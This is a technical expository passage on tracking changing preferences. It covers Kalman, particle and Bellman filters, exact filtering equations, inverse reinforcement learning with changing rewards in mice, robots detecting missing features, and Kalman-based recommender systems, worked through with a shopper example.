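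The observation noise setting matters when this method is used to track changing preferences. Zhou and Biyik fix the observation noise $R$ at 0.07 instead of using $p(1-p)$. With a fixed $R$, the gain goes to zero as the predicted choice becomes nearly certain, so even a surprising choice barely changes the estimate. Suppose Nadia has $m^- = 6$ and $P^- = 1$, and she buys B. With $R = p(1-p)$ the estimate falls by 0.995, very close to the exact 0.99, but with $R = 0.07$ it falls by only 0.035. The estimate could therefore stay wrong for a long time after her preference completely reverses.

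The process noise is 0.0001 per comparison, and Zhou and Biyik describe it as weak regularisation that prevents overfitting. Over 60 comparisons it adds 0.006 to the variance, less than a tenth of the starting variance of 0.07. Much higher values stopped the network from learning. Since the simulated reward stays the same throughout a run, the experiments don't test whether the filter can track a changing preference.

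### The exact equations

All these filters force the belief back into a bell curve after every observation. The exact alternative is to update the whole probability density. For continuous measurements, Ruslan Stratonovich and Harold Kushner found the equation for this around 1960. Suppose the state moves according to $dw = a(w)\,dt + q\,dB$, and the measurement is $dy = h(w)\,dt + r\,dW$ with any curve $h$. The density $\pi(w,t)$ of the state, given the measurements so far, then follows

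$$d\pi = \left[-\frac{\partial (a\pi)}{\partial w} + \frac{q^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \pi}{\partial w^2}\right]dt + \pi\,\frac{h - \hat h}{r^2}\,(dy - \hat h\,dt)$$

where $\hat h$ is the average of $h(w)$ under the current density. The square bracket is the prediction step. It shifts the density along with the predictable movement and spreads it out to allow for the random part. The last term is the update. When the measurement is higher than expected, it raises the density wherever $h(w)$ is above average and lowers it elsewhere.

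Multiplying by $w$ and integrating gives an equation for the mean, whose gain is the covariance of $w$ and $h(w)$ divided by $r^2$. If $h(w) = cw$, that covariance is $cP$ and the gain is $Pc/r^2$, as in the Kalman-Bucy filter. The equation for the variance contains the innovation multiplied by the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the density is. A bell curve is symmetric, so this term is zero and the data do not affect the Kalman-Bucy variance.

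When $h$ is curved, the terms no longer vanish. The covariance of $w$ and $h(w)$ depends on the shape of the density, so the mean and variance aren't enough to calculate it. An equation for the missing average contains further averages, which need their own equations, and this never ends. In general, no finite list of numbers is enough, so the filter has to keep track of the entire function $\pi$. Mathematicians therefore call the problem infinite-dimensional.

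Moshe Zakai found a simpler version in 1969. It describes a density $\rho$ that doesn't have to add up to one:

$$d\rho = \left[-\frac{\partial (a\rho)}{\partial w} + \frac{q^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \rho}{\partial w^2}\right]dt + \rho\,\frac{h}{r^2}\,dy$$

Dividing $\rho$ by its total at any moment gives $\pi$. The equation is linear in $\rho$ because $\hat h$ no longer appears, so it is much easier to analyse and to solve numerically. However, the unknown is still a whole function.

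Nadia's purchases arrive one at a time and have no Gaussian noise, so the procedure is slightly different. Between purchases, the density follows only the part of the equation in square brackets. At each purchase, the assistant multiplies the density by the S-curve for what she bought. A computer can do this on a grid of possible weights. Duffield and colleagues report that the computation for one step scales with the square of the number of grid points. If the state takes only those values, the grid adds no approximation error.

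For a single weight, 100 grid points are plenty and the calculation is instant, so the assistant has little reason to use another method. The grid becomes impractical as weights are added. The kidney study described each patient by eight features, so a grid with 100 points for each weight would have $10^{16}$ points.

### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief by a large number of guesses, called particles. In the most common version, the bootstrap particle filter, the assistant would do the following:

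1. Draw, say, 1,000 possible values of $w$ from the initial belief.
2. Before each purchase, move every particle by its own random step from the motion model.
3. After the purchase, give each particle a weight equal to the probability of that purchase if the particle were Nadia's true $w$.
4. Draw 1,000 new particles from the old ones with probabilities proportional to these weights, and return to step 2.

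Suppose there are only four particles, at $-1$, 0, 1 and 2, and Nadia buys A. Their weights are 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, which become 11, 21, 31 and 37 percent after rescaling. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.93. Step 4 will probably copy the particle at 2, and the one at $-1$ will probably disappear.

None of these steps requires Gaussian distributions or linear models. The assistant only needs to simulate the motion model and calculate the probability of a choice. A particle filter can therefore handle sudden jumps, weights that can't be negative, and a belief with two peaks. Zhou and Biyik mention particle filters as a possible way to handle disagreement among annotators.

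A particle filter's estimates contain random error, so two runs on the same purchases give slightly different answers. With 1,000 particles, the estimated mean in the first example above is typically off by about 0.03. Reducing that error to 0.003 takes 100,000 particles.

A large number of weights is a more serious problem. In high dimensions, nearly all the particles fit the observations badly, and after step 4 the filter is left with copies of the few that fit better. Keeping the error constant can require exponentially more particles as dimensions are added. Duffield and colleagues avoid this in their particle method for player ratings by treating each player's skill separately, which is again an approximation. A 200-dimensional subspace like that of PreferenceEKF would be far too large for a plain bootstrap filter.

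### Filters that follow the peak

A cheaper option is to find the highest point of the posterior instead of its whole shape. Lange (2024), in *Short & simple introduction to Bellman filtering and smoothing*, describes a filter of this kind, which takes its name from Richard Bellman's method of dynamic programming. With a Gaussian random walk, the prediction step is the same as in the Kalman filter. The update chooses the value of $w$ that maximises

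$$\log p(y \mid w) - \frac{(w - m^-)^2}{2P^-}$$

The first term rewards values that explain the choice well, and the second penalises values far from the prediction. The penalty is weaker when the assistant is less certain of its prediction. For a linear measurement with Gaussian noise, maximising the two terms together gives exactly the Kalman update.

For the logistic rule, setting the derivative to zero gives

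$$m = m^- + P^-x\,\bigl(y - p(m)\bigr)$$

The new estimate $m$ appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to solve for it iteratively, in a few steps. The extended Kalman filter differs mainly in that it calculates the probability and the slope at the old estimate and then updates in a single step. The new variance comes from the familiar formula $1/P = 1/P^- + p(1-p)x^2$, but with $p$ calculated at the new estimate.

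The following table compares the methods for the purchases discussed above, all with $x = 1$. Each cell gives a mean or estimate, with the variance in brackets.

| Belief before | Nadia buys | Exact posterior | Extended Kalman filter | Bellman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | A | 0.41 (0.83) | 0.40 (0.80) | 0.40 (0.81) |
| 3 (1) | A | 3.06 (0.95) | 3.05 (0.96) | 3.05 (0.96) |
| 3 (1) | B | 2.14 (0.91) | 2.09 (0.96) | 2.11 (0.91) |
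| 3 (4) | B | 0.60 (2.41) | −0.23 (3.39) | 0.51 (2.06) |

The two filters give almost the same results except when an uncertain assistant sees a surprising choice. In the last row, the Bellman filter's estimate is much closer and at least has the right sign, though its variance is too small. PreferenceEKF uses a related method, the iterated extended Kalman filter, which recomputes the tangent line five times for each answer.

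Lange (2020), in *Bellman filtering for state-space models*, reports that in simulations the method performs about as well as the best simulation-based techniques, with a fraction of the computation. It also works in many dimensions. But it still describes the belief by one peak and one width, so it can't represent two competing explanations of Nadia's behaviour.

The mathematical guarantees are also weaker for choices than for ordinary measurements. The logistic rule is smooth and its logarithm is concave (it never curves upwards), so the maximum always exists and is unique. But Lange's proof that each update pulls the estimate towards a small region around the true state also requires the curvature to stay above some minimum everywhere. For a choice, the curvature is $p(1-p)x^2$, which approaches zero when one option is almost certain to be chosen, so the guarantee fails where choices also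 provide little information.

Two other methods for rating players make different compromises. TrueSkill, which can rate players of online games, keeps only the mean and variance of the exact posterior after each result. To get formulas for them, it replaces the logistic curve with the very similar cumulative curve of a Gaussian. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* finds the most probable path of every player's strength over their entire history, so the amount of computation per step is no longer fixed. In Coulom's experiments, it predicted results better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill. It takes more computation than they do, but adding a game still took less than a thousandth of a second. A shopper's history is short by comparison, so an assistant could probably refit all of it too.

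### Limiting the pull of one odd observation

A better approximation doesn't help if the observation model assigns the wrong probability to rare events. Nadia's answer of 12 euros moved the linear filter's estimate by 2.3 euros because an error that large is almost impossible under Gaussian noise.

A heavy-tailed noise model allows for an occasional large error. The usual choice is Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls off much more slowly. With this noise, beyond a certain point, the further an answer is from the prediction, the less influence it has. If the prediction is again 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and the noise has four degrees of freedom and the same variance of 1, the peak of the posterior moves by 0.43 euros after an answer of 2, but by only 0.11 after an answer of 12.

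The extra computation is small. The logarithm of the t distribution isn't concave, so the posterior can have two peaks, one near the prediction and one near the odd answer. Lange notes that the update remains well defined if the prediction is precise enough, which it is here. If the assistant were more uncertain, the update might not be well defined.

Choices already limit the damage to some extent, because the innovation can never exceed 1. But one purchase can still move the estimate by nearly $P^-x$, which is a lot when the assistant is uncertain or the options are very different. The observation model can also allow for Nadia's hurried purchases of whatever is listed first. If the order on the page is random, a simple version is

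$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-xw}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of purchases she makes without looking. However strong her preference is, the probability of an odd purchase now never falls below $\varepsilon/2$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a prior of mean 3 and variance 1, a purchase of B lowers the exact posterior mean by 0.48 instead of 0.86. With a prior mean of 6, the drop is only 0.07 instead of 0.99, because it is more likely that she wasn't looking when the purchase is less expected.

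This protection makes the assistant slower to notice a real change. If the mean starts at 3 and Nadia buys B three times in a row, the exact posterior mean falls to 0.92 under the plain logistic rule and to 1.36 with the allowance for hurried purchases. Repeated purchases therefore still lower the estimate considerably, but the calculation assumes that her lapses are independent. If the shop lists the cheap detergent first every week during a busy month, the assistant will count each hurried purchase as fresh evidence that her preferences have changed.

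## Gradual drift, sudden switches and new considerations

Until now Nadia's weight has mostly followed a random walk, which describes someone whose changes of mind accumulate and never wear off. The best forecast of her weight in ten years is its value today. With $q = 0.5$ a year, as before, the forecast error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 euros.

Mean reversion describes someone with a settled character. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 a year, half of any new enthusiasm fades in 1.4 years, and her weight rarely strays more than 1 euro from its long-run level. If her conversion is permanent, the filter will pull its estimate back towards her old values whenever there is little evidence.

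In a jump process, her weight stays the same until something happens to her. Suppose this happens once every four years on average, and the jump has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 euro. The variance per year is then $0.25 \times 1^2 = 0.25$, the same as $q^2$ for the random walk. A Kalman filter uses only this variance, so its gain is the same for both. But her weight changes every week under the random walk, while under the jump process there is a 78 percent chance that it doesn't change in a given year.

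In a hidden Markov chain, the weight takes one of a few possible values and has a fixed probability of switching between them. The first tracking example, with its 5 percent chance of a switch, used such a chain. The model suits a shopper who turns frugal at the end of every month, because the weight can return to exactly its old value, but it is a rather poor fit for someone who has changed for good.

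### A filter for sudden switches

William Wonham worked out the continuous-time filter for such a chain in the 1960s. Suppose the weight is either $x_0$ or $x_1$, moves up at rate $\lambda_{01}$ and down at rate $\lambda_{10}$, and the measurement is again $dy = x\,dt + r\,dW$. Let $p$ be the probability that the weight is currently $x_1$. Then

$$dp = \bigl[\lambda_{01}(1-p) - \lambda_{10}\,p\bigr]dt + p(1-p)\,\frac{x_1 - x_0}{r^2}\,(dy - m\,dt), \qquad m = x_0 + (x_1 - x_0)p$$

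As before, the term in square brackets is the prediction step and the rest is the update. Multiplying the factor in front of the innovation by $x_1 - x_0$ gives the gain for the estimate $m$. This gain is $V/r^2$, where $V = p(1-p)(x_1-x_0)^2$ is the variance of the belief.

The Kalman-Bucy gain has the same form, $P/r^2$, but $V$, unlike $P$, depends on the data. $V$ is close to zero when $p$ is near zero or one, and it rises when surprising measurements push $p$ towards one half. The filter therefore becomes more responsive when something seems to have changed. The filter is exact, and for two values it only has to store one number.

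Suppose Nadia's weight jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 after a chemical spill near her home, and the assistant asks its weekly question with $R = 1$. A two-state filter is set to a 0.25 percent chance of a switch each week, which gives a weekly variance of $0.0025 \times 2^2 = 0.01$. This equals $Q$ in the earlier worked example, so the Kalman filter's gain is again 0.095. Suppose also that her answers are exactly right every week, to isolate the lag, although both filters are designed for noisy answers.

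| Weeks since the jump | Kalman estimate | Two-state estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 2.50 |
| 24 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

In the first week the two-state filter's estimate moves less than the Kalman filter's, because a single high answer is more likely to be noise than a rare switch. By the fourth week noise is no longer a good explanation, and the two-state estimate has covered nine tenths of the distance. The Kalman filter takes 24 weeks to get that far.

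But the two-state filter is only this fast because it is given both values in advance. If Nadia's weight had moved to 1.5 instead, her answers would favour neither of those values. After a year the two-state estimate would be 0.73, and the Kalman estimate would be 1.49. Nobody can list in advance the values Nadia's weight will take, so it seems safer to let the weight jump to any value, which a particle filter can handle.

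### Actions that serve a plan

Nadia's choice between two detergents depended only on the detergents themselves, but many actions make sense only as steps towards something later. Suppose she buys a refillable bottle that costs 8 euros more than an ordinary one and avoids one unit of harm at each of ten refills. An assistant that counts only the first refill will conclude that her weight is probably above 8 euros per unit. If it counts all ten, the break-even weight is 0.80 euros per unit. If she expected to refill the bottle only twice, it is 4 euros.

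So the observation model has to include her plans. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from actions, usually does this with a recursive equation. For an agent at position $s$ that can take action $a$,

$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q_t(s',a')$$

Here $r_t(s)$ is the reward for being at $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to position $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. The logarithm of the sum is a soft maximum, which is close to the value of the best next action but allows for some inconsistency in choices. The probability of an action is proportional to $\exp Q_t(s,a)$. This is the logistic choice rule again, with expected future reward in place of the utility of a single option.

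$Q$ appears on both sides, so a computer has to solve the equation for all positions together. It also has to solve the equation again for every reward function it considers. A particle filter with 1,000 guesses about the reward would have to solve 1,000 planning problems at each step.

A single action can also reveal very little. If the way to the water and the way home begin with the same turn, seeing an animal take that turn doesn't show which one it wants.

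### Mice in a maze

The best-developed work on changing rewards concerns mice. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten were thirsty and could find water at one end point, while ten others were not thirsty and had no water in their maze.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, gave the mice a reward function that changes during each trip into the maze:

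$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a "goal map", which assigns a fixed reward to every position, and the weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ follow a Gaussian random walk. This is the motion model from Nadia's case, except that the method has to learn the features as well as the weights. It alternates between improving the maps with the weights held fixed and improving the weights with the maps held fixed.

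For the thirsty mice, the data were 200 similar trips, a fifth of them held out for testing. The method found two maps, one for water and one for home. The reward for water was high at the start, and the reward for home overtook it after about 6 seconds. From 207 trips by the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded leaving the entrance. In both groups it predicted the held-out trips much better than methods with a fixed reward.

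The method fits a single course of the weights to all the trips of a group, so the weights don't show how any one animal's preferences changed. Ashwood and colleagues say it needs more than a hundred trips. Pooling can also make sudden changes look gradual. If every mouse lost interest in water abruptly, but at different times, the shared weight would still decline smoothly.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models changes in preference as sudden switches. In this model, a mouse has a few separate reward functions, called intentions, and a hidden Markov chain determines which one is active. The fitting procedure estimates how likely each intention is at every step, fits a reward function to the steps assigned to each intention, and repeats.

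On the same trips, this model predicted held-out behaviour better than the smooth one. Two intentions gave the best balance of fit and simplicity: "thirsty" and "tired" for the mice in need of water, and "exploring" and "tired" for the rest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function probably describes the mice's changing intentions better than a smooth one. Averaged over all 200 trips, the probability of the thirsty intention still fell gradually, as expected if the mice switched at different times.

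The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling switches, though, because the two methods also solve the planning problem differently. In a simulated 5-by-5 maze, Zhu and colleagues' method did better even when both methods had only one fixed reward function, so some of its advantage must come from something else. The simulated agent also switched abruptly by design, which favoured their model. A better test would run both motion models with the same solver.

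In Zhu and colleagues' other experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse was right 75 percent of the time. They used their model to identify three intentions. In the one they call exploitation, the mice were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 64 and 56 percent in the other two. These are probably not different goals, since the mice presumably wanted water throughout, and after it moved they no longer knew where it was.

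Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add two kinds of memory in a method called SWIRL. The probability of a switch depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. This made sense in the labyrinth because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had nothing to gain by staying.

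The SWIRL study cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 stretches of 500 steps each, whereas the earlier studies had used selected trips of about 20 steps. It found three modes, for water, home and exploring. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both kinds of memory improved predictions on held-out stretches.

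In a second dataset, mice wandered around an empty arena, and each step was a type of behaviour such as grooming or sniffing. Letting switches depend on the current behaviour helped again, but history-dependent rewards made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues think this may be because they merged repeated behaviours when preparing the data, which left the steps with very different lengths.

Shoppers' preferences also depend on their recent actions. Someone who bought detergent last week doesn't want more this week, and a filter without memory would register two changes of taste every month. This dependence also breaks an assumption of the ordinary Kalman filter, whose motion model for the hidden state doesn't account for what the person has just done.

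This evidence all comes from animals over seconds or hours, and the goals that changed were thirst, fatigue and curiosity. Whether a person's values change gradually or in steps over two years is a separate question. The methods also mostly work after the fact, fitting their parameters to a complete set of recordings and testing them on others from the same experiment. None of the three studies tracked an animal's goals live while learning how quickly those goals change.

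### Why changing rewards are harder to identify

Even a fixed reward function is ambiguous. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the problem gets worse when the reward can change at every step. Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action at every position and time, $\pi_t(a \mid s)$. Every reward function of the form

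$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s)$$

then explains the behaviour perfectly, where $\nu_t(s)$ can be any function of position and time that is zero after the last step. It represents the total future reward that the agent expects from position $s$. The observer can choose it freely, because raising the expected future reward at a position and lowering the reward for moving there leaves every action as attractive as before.

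In a 5-by-5 maze over 50 steps, this leaves $25 \times 50 = 1{,}250$ numbers undetermined, even with perfect knowledge of the behaviour. A fixed reward function has to fit all 50 steps, which can remove most of this freedom. If the reward can differ at every step, only the observer's assumptions about change link one step to the next. Similarly, if Nadia's weights could take any value every week, a week-long change in her preferences would explain every odd purchase, and no purchase would be evidence about the next.

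Ashwood and colleagues model the reward function's change over time as a random walk. Shehab and colleagues instead look for the time-varying reward function with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour in it. When none can, it records a switch and starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches and that the computation stays manageable.

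They tested it in a simulated 5-by-5 maze with five switches at random times and ten different sets of rewards:

| Trajectories observed | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

The algorithm needs so much data partly because it makes few assumptions. It estimates the agent's behaviour separately for each position and time step, and the reward can take any value for each combination of position and action. Ashwood and colleagues managed with 200 trips because they assumed a few goal maps and smooth change. An assistant therefore doesn't necessarily need millions of purchases, but with fewer data, its estimates depend more on the motion model, and Nadia provides only one trajectory.

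When the algorithm miscounted the switches, it always found too few, so with limited data it makes the agent look more constant than it is. A random-walk model errs differently, by spreading a sudden change over several steps.

Shehab and colleagues also assume that the agent knows in advance how its rewards will change and plans accordingly, whereas the mice in Ashwood and colleagues' model plan as if their present goals would last forever. People are probably somewhere in between. If Nadia suspects that her green phase will pass, she may not buy the refillable bottle even though she cares a great deal about the environment today.

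### Learning at a constant rate

An observer who doesn't trust any motion model can keep learning at a constant rate, as the Kalman filter does in its steady state. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, analyse a more general learner of this type. This learner reconstructs a reward function from the behaviour of agents trying to maximise it, each taking small steps in the direction that seems to increase the reward.

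The reward function jumps between several versions according to a Markov chain that the learner knows nothing about. What happens depends on the learner's step size $\mu$ and the rate of the jumps $\eta$:

- If $\eta$ is much smaller than $\mu$, the reward is practically constant on the learner's timescale, and the learner has time to find it.
- If the two are about equal, the learner moves randomly towards the current version and changes course whenever the reward jumps.
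- If $\eta$ is much larger than $\mu$, the learner ends up with an average of all the versions, weighted by how much of the time each one applies.

In Nadia's version of the last case, her weight would alternate between 0.5 and 2.5 from week to week. A filter with a ten-week memory would stay near 1.5, a preference she never has. A basket chosen for that weight could be wrong every week, even though the average error would be zero.

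The theorem doesn't apply directly to shopping, because its learner observes noisy slopes of the reward function rather than choices. It also describes the limit as the step size goes to zero, so it doesn't give the error for a particular step size and amount of data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) lists a finite-sample analysis among the chapters still to be written.

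### A consideration that isn't on the list

Every motion model so far changes only the weights of features that someone chose at the start. Suppose Nadia begins to care about animal testing, but the assistant's list contains only price and environmental harm. No change in those two weights, gradual or sudden, can represent her new concern.

The assistant will still produce an estimate. Take two detergents at the same price, with A one unit less harmful, and let Nadia's weight on harm stay at 1.5 throughout. She would now also pay 4 euros to avoid a product tested on animals. In one shop, exactly one of the two detergents is free of animal testing, and it is equally often A or B. The logistic choice rule with $\beta = 1$ then gives the probability that she buys A as

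$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-5.5}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{2.5}}\right] \approx 0.54$$

Nadia buys the greener detergent 54 percent of the time. An assistant that doesn't know about animal testing will infer a weight of about 0.14 and conclude that she has almost stopped caring about the environment. In another shop, where the greener detergent is always the one free of animal testing, it would infer a weight of 5.5.

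The innovations in the first shop would not reveal the mistake, because the assistant's prediction of 54 percent matches the observed rate. The mistake shows only when the offers vary. If A were four units less harmful, the assistant would predict a green purchase with a probability of 64 percent, but Nadia would make one 94 percent of the time.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for this kind of failure in robots. They point out that methods which track uncertainty, including a Kalman filter over preference weights, only ask which of the available hypotheses is right. Their robot also considers whether any of them is. It does this by treating the choice consistency $\beta$ as unknown and estimating it together with the weights. If some combination of weights explains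 what the person does, $\beta$ comes out high. If even the best combination makes the person look almost random, $\beta$ is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask. (Since only the product of $\beta$ and the weights matters, they fix the length of the weight vector at 1.)

In their examples, a robot arm carries a cup, and the robot knows about three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot put most of its belief on the correct weights and the highest $\beta$. A real person's less tidy demonstration led to the same weights with a lower $\beta$. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot didn't know about, its belief spread almost evenly over all possible weights, at the lowest values of $\beta$.

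When people push a moving robot to correct it, there isn't time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes it straight down, so $u$ and $u^*$ are nearly equal and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who twists the arm to keep the cup upright also changes the cup's height a little, but with a much larger push than that change requires, so $\hat\beta$ is low.

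The robot then scales its learning by the probability that a known feature explains the push. In the upright-cup example, a robot with a fixed $\beta$ wrongly changed the weight it gave to distance from the table, and its movements began to oscillate. The robot that estimated $\beta$ barely changed that weight. It still didn't learn to keep the cup upright, since it had no feature for that.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature can look like slight noise in the person's behaviour, and that this becomes more likely as the robot's list of features grows. Nadia's purchases are a harder case than theirs because a yes or no reveals less about a misfit than a full movement of the robot's arm. An assistant using this method in the first shop would find her choices becoming less consistent, which could also mean that she is busy.

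Once the robot suspects that it is missing a feature, it needs help to learn it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method in which the person teaches the robot the feature by moving it from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. The paper extends this to changes in the scene, such as moving the laptop instead of the arm. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs its questions at features whose importance is unclear, but it starts from a given list of candidates, so it doesn't supply missing ones. Even for a feature on the list, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that demonstrations alone can't distinguish a person who considers it unimportant from one who wasn't paying attention to it.

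Suppose the assistant does find out about animal testing. It can add a third weight with a mean of zero and a large variance, but its estimate for environmental harm is still 0.14, with a small variance after months of misread purchases. To correct that estimate, it has to rerun the filter on the original purchase records with the new feature included. Ordinary updates never need old data, so an assistant designed around the recursion may have deleted those records.

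## Tracking changing tastes in recommender systems and language models

The assistant missed Nadia's concern about animal testing because someone had written its list of features in advance. A recommender system suggests films or products by predicting how a person would rate them, and it learns its features from existing ratings. Film sites have collected many millions of dated ratings, so researchers could test filters for changing preferences on data from real people.

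### Tastes as a hidden vector

Picture a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a rating wherever someone has rated something. Nearly all the cells are empty. To predict what belongs in them, matrix factorization gives user $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$, gives film $j$ a list $v_j$ of the same length, and multiplies them term by term:

$$\hat y_{ij} = u_{i1}v_{j1} + u_{i2}v_{j2} + \dots + u_{iK}v_{jK}$$

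This is the weighted sum from Nadia's utility function, except that nobody looks up the features. An algorithm chooses the features and weights together so that the products match the known ratings. Suppose it gives a nature documentary the vector (4, 1), a thriller (1, 4) and Nadia (0.9, 0.2). It predicts that she will give the documentary 3.8 stars and the thriller 1.7. The first factor looks like "nature", but the algorithm doesn't label it, and a different choice of $K$ can produce completely different factors.

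Ordinary matrix factorization gives each user one vector for all time. But if the film vectors are known, a rating is a linear function of the user's vector plus noise, so that vector can be the hidden state of a Kalman filter. Sun, Varshney and Subbian (2011), in *Dynamic Matrix Factorization*, built a recommender this way:

$$u_t = A\,u_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = V_t\,u_t + z_t$$

The rows of $V_t$ are the vectors of the items the user rated at time $t$, and $w_t$ and $z_t$ are the process noise and observation noise. Each user has a separate filter, but all filters share the same item vectors. The algorithm learns the item vectors, the matrix $A$ and the noise variances by repeating two steps. It runs a filter and a smoother for every user with its current parameter estimates, then picks the parameters that best fit the results.

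Sun and colleagues keep this manageable by using the same $A$ and the same variances for everyone. This partly solves the problem of choosing $Q$, because hundreds of people's ratings provide much more information about the usual pace of change than one shopper's purchases do, but the usual pace may be wrong for Nadia.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, with 500 users who each rated two or three items per time step. It tracked the users' vectors almost as well as a smoother given the true parameters. Static matrix factorization did poorly, and so did timeSVD, a component of the system that won Netflix's prize for predicting ratings. But the artificial users changed exactly as the model assumes. The researchers avoided the Netflix data partly because it wasn't clear that real users change in this way.

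### A hundred million ratings

*A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (Gultekin and Paisley, 2015) uses real ratings. Its user and film vectors follow random walks in continuous time. In the time $\Delta t$ since a user's last rating, the variance of each number in the user's vector grows by $\alpha\,\Delta t$. The filter therefore applies a larger gain to a new rating from a user who returns after a year than to one from a user who rated a film yesterday.

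Now the filter has to multiply two unknown vectors. A high rating could mean that the user has a strong taste for something the film has a little of, or a mild taste for something it has a lot of. The exact posterior links the two vectors and isn't Gaussian, so Gultekin and Paisley replace it with separate Gaussians for the user and the film, chosen to be as close to it as possible. With a single factor and observation noise $\sigma^2$, the user's new variance $P_u$ follows from

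$$\frac{1}{P_u} = \frac{1}{P_u^-} + \frac{m_v^2 + P_v}{\sigma^2}$$

where $m_v$ and $P_v$ are the mean and variance for the film. With $P_v = 0$ this is the ordinary Kalman update. But a larger $P_v$ makes the filter more certain about the user, which is backwards. Suppose Nadia's factor has a prior mean and variance of 1, $\sigma^2$ is 1, and the measured product is 1. If the film's factor is known to be 1, her variance falls to 0.50. If the film's factor instead has a mean and variance of 1, the correct variance for Nadia is about 0.65, but the approximation gives 0.46.

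The Netflix data contain 100 million ratings by about 480,000 users from 1999 to 2006, and the MovieLens data contain 10 million ratings by 71,000 users. The table gives the typical prediction error in stars (the root mean squared error) for models with 30 factors.

| Model | Netflix | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Kalman filter | 0.8540 | 0.7635 |
| The same filter without process noise | 0.8668 | 0.7786 |
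| Static model, same approximation | 0.8638 | 0.7865 |
| Static Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.9047 | 0.8472 |

Only the first two rows can be compared fairly, because only they come from the same test. Between them, process noise reduces the error by 1.5 percent on Netflix and 1.9 percent on MovieLens. Those two models predicted every rating before learning from it, and their scores count only cases in which both the user and the film already had 200 ratings. The static models predicted a random 5 percent of the ratings and could learn from ratings made later than the ones they predicted.

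Some of that gain may come from changes in the film vectors rather than in users' tastes, since a film's reputation can rise or fall. Gultekin and Paisley saw no clear change in most users' preferences, which they found plausible because few people fundamentally change their taste. They used one value of $\alpha$ for all users. When they applied the model to share prices, they let each company's process noise vary over time, and it rose for steel companies during the 2008 financial crisis. A separate value for each user might similarly have helped identify the few whose tastes were changing.

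Lo, Liao and Chang (2015), in *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences*, fitted a separate model of how each user's preference vector moved over time and predicted the most recent ratings from the earlier ones. The error was lower than that of static matrix factorization by 0.24 percent on a newer MovieLens dataset, by 0.8 and 0.9 percent on two other sites, and by 5 percent on Ciao, a small shopping site with 826 test ratings. Most of the gain came from users whose vectors had moved.

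For one of those users, the static model predicted between 3.1 and 3.8 stars for the last five ratings, which were two fours and three fives. The model of Lo and colleagues raised all five predictions by about 20 percent and came much closer. The user may have come to like these products more, but a person who had become more generous with stars would produce the same data. A change in the relative ratings of different kinds of product would be better evidence of a change in taste.

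Later recommenders have mostly kept the changing user vector but not the Kalman equations. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (2025) describes models that use a learned function to compute a user's new vector from the old one, the time elapsed and the current context. Such a function can represent much more complicated changes than a random walk, but it doesn't automatically provide a variance. The review also describes systems that put information about time into a language model's prompt.

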